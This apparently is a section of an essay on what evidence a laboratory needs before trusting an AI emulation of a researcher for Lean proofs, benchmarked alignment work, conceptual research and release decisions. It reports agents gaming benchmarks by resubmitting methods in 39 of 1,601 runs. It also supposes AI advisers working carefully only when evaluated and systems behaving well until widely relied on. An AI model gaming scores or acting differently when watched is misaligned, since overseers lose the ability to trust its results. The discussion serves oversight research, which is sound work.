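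## Further evidence for each kind of work

An emulation that consults the original is still only as good as the original's answers. For some tasks, the laboratory can check the work by computer or experiment instead of asking the original. The evidence the laboratory should seek beyond a pass depends mostly on whether such a check exists and on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

### Proofs that a program can check

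Mathematics has the strongest outside check. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, it makes no difference whether a professor or an emulation wrote it.

In November 2026, mathematicians could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before anyone understood it, because Lean had checked it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had produced the proof with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of code with no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

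The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they confirmed:

1. Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people tried this and got the same result.
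3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages, so a bug in Lean's own kernel could not explain the result.

These checks were quick. One independent checker went through the whole proof in less than half an hour, as Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

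Computers can do almost all of this, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. That was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which is short and well known, but it can be harder to see what other Lean proofs establish. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blog post that set out the four criteria, discusses 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a hurried reader could easily have assumed so.

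OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December is a similar case. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the Lean proof establishes that one counterexample exists, which is enough to settle the conjecture. The Lean proof doesn't cover the further claim in the accompanying papers that there are infinitely many counterexamples. It also takes a different route from the main paper, so it doesn't check that paper's argument.

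Definitions are a bigger problem in AI safety, where no library contains an agreed meaning of "honest" or "safe". Suppose a laboratory wants a proof that a filter blocks every message containing a password. The emulation defines a set of such messages and proves that the filter blocks everything in it, but a mistake in the definition leaves the set empty. Lean correctly accepts the proof because any claim about every member of an empty set is true.

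A pass gives some reason to expect the emulation to define "containing a password" as the original would. The original should still read the definition, which may take one page of a proof with thousands of lines. A colleague should read it too, because the original and the emulation may overlook the same mistake.

Ordinary software usually has a weaker check than a formal proof, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Most of the students' missile programs passed 200 test cases and then failed at least one of the next million. Tests also miss side effects that nobody thought to look for, like the phone signals in Yudkowsky's example. A pass doesn't rule out either problem, so the laboratory needs more varied tests and should restrict what the program can do on its computers.

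### Work that a benchmark can score

Experimental results are rarely as clear as Lean's verdicts, but a good set of benchmarks can come fairly close. In their August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, Chen and colleagues gave each of the ten alignment failures its own set of benchmarks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in writing, train a small model with it for about half an hour, receive scores on three to five benchmarks, and then try to improve on them. Other programs rejected methods that used test data or damaged the model's general abilities.

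The researchers measured how much each method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The best results ranged from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. These figures are probably too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and every score had a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best one would look about five points better than it was.

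For this reason, each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and usually reduced bad behaviour in conversations where another AI tried to provoke it. Having several benchmarks mattered because when agents had only one to improve, their gains did not carry over to other tests.

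The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the researchers' best idea for a given failure. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets of runs did about equally well. This suggests that when a problem has good benchmarks, a copy of a particular researcher may add little to a general-purpose agent, however faithful the copy is.

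Scored work still needs some supervision. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might be more difficult to catch.

The benchmarks cover only ten known faults, so they can't measure progress on new or rare ones. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which a half-hour experiment can't show. The study tested general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so the methods could have damaged other abilities undetected. It also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

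*Automation collapse*, a forum post about checking AI-written safety methods, explains why more experiments don't fully solve this. Suppose an AI invents a training method, and people accept it because the resulting models behave well in tests. Somebody still has to argue that an unsafe model would have failed those tests. According to *Automation collapse*, people can make that argument themselves, as they would for a method of their own, or they can check the AI's reasoning, which may be hard to follow. If they check the AI's reasoning, the laboratory is again relying on someone's judgement.

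Bad test results can also mislead. An agent looking for misbehaviour might reword a harmless request thousands of times until the model does something alarming. The behaviour would be real but might almost never occur in ordinary use. An emulation that shares the original's sense of what is realistic could help interpret such a result, but we can't tell from the benchmark score whether its interpretation is right.

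### Experiments that need interpretation

Carlsmith classifies research by how people can evaluate it. The kind that is easiest to evaluate has a number to improve, such as a benchmark score. In what he calls normal science, people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments or check them mathematically. In conceptual research, they have to rely mainly on thinking and arguing.

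The classification doesn't depend on how much insight the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because other physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

Much alignment research is normal science by this standard, and Carlsmith calls it empirical alignment research. In one of his examples, experimenters fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Conceptual alignment research includes defining what an agent is, working out how an AI system might become dangerous, and building an overall argument that a system is safe.

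A pass is probably most useful for empirical work that the original can judge but nobody can score. For example, the laboratory may want to know which of three experiments to run next, or what is wrong with a draft paper. It would normally ask the original, so an emulation with similar judgement is a reasonable substitute. If the emulation gives bad advice, the next experiment will often reveal it.

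The laboratory should still measure how often the emulation is wrong on questions with known answers, and the original should review some of the emulation's real work. The review can be fairly light if mistakes do little harm. Suppose the emulation begins to recommend pointless experiments 20% of the time. The original reads five randomly chosen recommendations a month and recognises 60% of the bad ones. The chance of noticing at least one bad recommendation within a month is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%. Within three months, it is about 85%. A laboratory that risks only a few wasted weeks might accept these odds, but a laboratory that risks a dangerous release should require better ones.

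### Starting with empirical research

Carlsmith argues that AI developers should expect to automate empirical alignment research first and then use the automated research to help automate conceptual research. People have a good record of evaluating experimental science, and companies that want AI systems to do biology or physics will have to solve many of the same problems. People have a much weaker record in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, where disagreements can last indefinitely.

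A laboratory with many automated experimenters could use them to improve its methods of evaluating conceptual work. For example, it could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those readers catch the mistakes. It could also train a system on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still evaluate. If the system did well on the harder problems, that would be some evidence that it would also do well on problems too hard for anyone to evaluate.

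In his essay, Carlsmith writes that developers would quickly have an automated researcher as good as the best humans if an AI trained on the output of a top researcher, called Bob, kept acting like Bob in areas where nobody could evaluate its work. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether this would work, but thinks people can investigate it by experiment. For example, an organiser could train an emulation only on Bob's experimental papers and then test whether Bob could distinguish its answers to conceptual questions from his own. If he could not, this would show that fidelity can extend from one kind of work to another, but not that Bob's conceptual views are correct.

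Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI researcher as good as top humans without first making major conceptual advances, much as they might build an AI physicist without doing much new physics. But he doesn't claim that experiments will be enough to get all the way to safe superintelligence. He accepts that somebody will have to combine the experimental evidence into an argument that the system is safe, and that this is partly conceptual work.

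Clymer is more hopeful about conceptual questions. He suggests that developers reward AI agents for how they reach conclusions, including how they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. Graders would work on questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like gun control. Developers would train several advisers in slightly different ways and have them debate. To test the method, developers could withhold everything published after 2020 and see whether the advisers rediscovered later findings.

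One commenter objected that an AI could tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate, unless developers severely restricted what it knew. Advisers that could tell the difference might do careful work only when someone could check it. The test is still worthwhile, but it would be most convincing for advisers that had shown no sign of behaving differently when evaluated.

### Combining the results

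Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that even if each experiment has a clear result, combining the results into an overall safety assessment still requires hard judgements. Carlsmith concedes that this step is partly conceptual.

The difficulty begins with single experiments, because someone has to decide how far a result from a small model applies to a larger one. Even work that seems routine, such as searching for bad behaviour, involves choosing which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them.

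Dividing the assessment into smaller questions can help if those questions are easier to judge. But their answers are probabilities that may depend on one another, so people can't combine them like the steps of a proof. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are correlated. An extreme example has three papers and four equally likely outcomes: only the first is wrong, only the second is, only the third is, or all three are. Each paper is then wrong half of the time. Any two are both wrong 25% of the time, as they would be if they were independent, so someone who compared the papers two at a time would find nothing unusual. But all three are also wrong 25% of the time, which is twice the 12.5% that independence would predict.

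This is a good objection to treating many checked results as a checked conclusion, but a weaker one to starting with empirical research, because experiments can also test how well people and AI systems combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues propose asking agents to predict sets of related events whose outcomes are already known. They also suggest that an agent could replace a large body of research with a few new studies that carry most of the same information, so that people would have less to read and fewer hidden connections to miss. Another agent would then try to predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies alone, which would show how much information had been lost.

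Passing the indistinguishability test adds little evidence that an emulation can combine the results of thousands of experiments. The original may be excellent at judging one experiment but has probably never done this, and a faithful copy would have no more practice.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

A decision to release an AI system may depend on every kind of work described so far, and the laboratory may not be able to reverse it. The most useful addition may be a staged release, in which the laboratory gives the system to, for example, 100 users, watches what happens, and then extends it to 10,000. At each stage, the laboratory can measure part of what it would otherwise have to predict.

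A gradual release protects against faults that show up early and do limited harm, but not against a system that behaves well until many people depend on it, or against harm that even 100 users could cause. People therefore need to make the final decision, with advice from experts who don't share the original's assumptions.

The emulation can still help by looking for reasons not to proceed. Checking a mistaken objection takes time, but a mistaken approval could lead to disaster, so the laboratory could allow the emulation to delay a release but never to authorise one. The absence of an objection should count for little, because the emulation may have missed the same problems as the original.

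### Three cheaper additions

Some extra evidence takes much less work to gather than thousands of new test answers. The first step is probably to have someone with different blind spots read the emulation's answers, since those already exist. A colleague who spent five minutes on each answer could read all 200 in about 17 hours.

Suppose the original catches 30% of serious faults and the colleague catches 60%. If they notice faults independently, together they catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.4, or 72%. If neither flags anything, the upper limit on the emulation's fault rate falls from 5% to about 2.1%. If the colleague's 60% includes everything the original catches, the limit is still 2.5%. But a colleague who catches only the same 30% as the original leaves the limit at 5%. A statistician from another field may therefore be more useful than a close collaborator.

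A second reader can't correct a mistaken belief that everyone in the field shares, so the organiser needs questions with known answers. Those that the original gets wrong are especially informative. If the original is wrong 10% of the time, they would have to answer about 400 questions to produce 40 mistakes, which would take about 33 hours at five minutes per question. The emulation can then answer those 40 questions in minutes, and nobody has to judge the style of its answers.

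If half of the original's 40 mistakes were slips, a perfect copy would repeat only about 21 of them. An emulation that repeats about that many has probably inherited the original's mistaken beliefs, and the laboratory should find another way to check work that depends on those beliefs. An emulation that answers 35 of the 40 questions correctly is less faithful but more useful on these questions. An emulation that gets most of them wrong in new ways has faults of its own that the original may not notice.

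Neither addition reveals much about a release decision, which may involve unusual evidence and a lot of pressure. The closest substitutes are past decisions with known consequences. The organiser can give the emulation the documents available the day before each decision and ask what it would have done. The decisions must be recent enough that their outcomes aren't in the underlying model's training data.

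Few past release decisions will be available for testing the emulation. If it makes no serious mistakes on 12 of these, its rate of serious mistakes on similar decisions could still be as high as 22%. Each case may also take days to prepare, so the laboratory should run this test only if it intends to use the emulation's advice on releases.

### The invented test, task by task

The table applies the result of the invented test (200 correct labels out of 400 and no flagged faults) to tasks the laboratory might give the emulation.

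| Task | What the pass supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which method to rerun tomorrow | Following the emulation's choice without checking it, because the rerun will expose most mistakes | An occasional review of its real choices |
| Prove a theorem in Lean | Very little, and the proof doesn't need it | Someone to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one |
| Find a prompt that makes a model lie | Very little | A trial of the prompt |
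| Reduce a known fault that has benchmarks | Very little, since a general-purpose agent may do as well | A held-out benchmark, monitoring for cheating and a search for side effects |
| Review a colleague's draft | An expectation that most objections will resemble the original's | A catch rate for each kind of fault and a reader with different blind spots |
| Carry out a 50-step project | Some confidence in single steps, but not in the whole project | Reviews at regular intervals and tests on complete projects |
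| Predict whether a training method will work on a much more capable model | A belief that the original can't rule the prediction out | Evidence that the original, or anyone else, can answer such questions |
| Combine ten papers into a safety assessment | A rough idea of how the original might weigh each paper | A search for shared assumptions by people who don't hold them |
| Approve the release of a new AI system | Almost nothing, because few or none of the 200 answers concerned such a decision | Tests on past decisions, a gradual release and a final decision by people |
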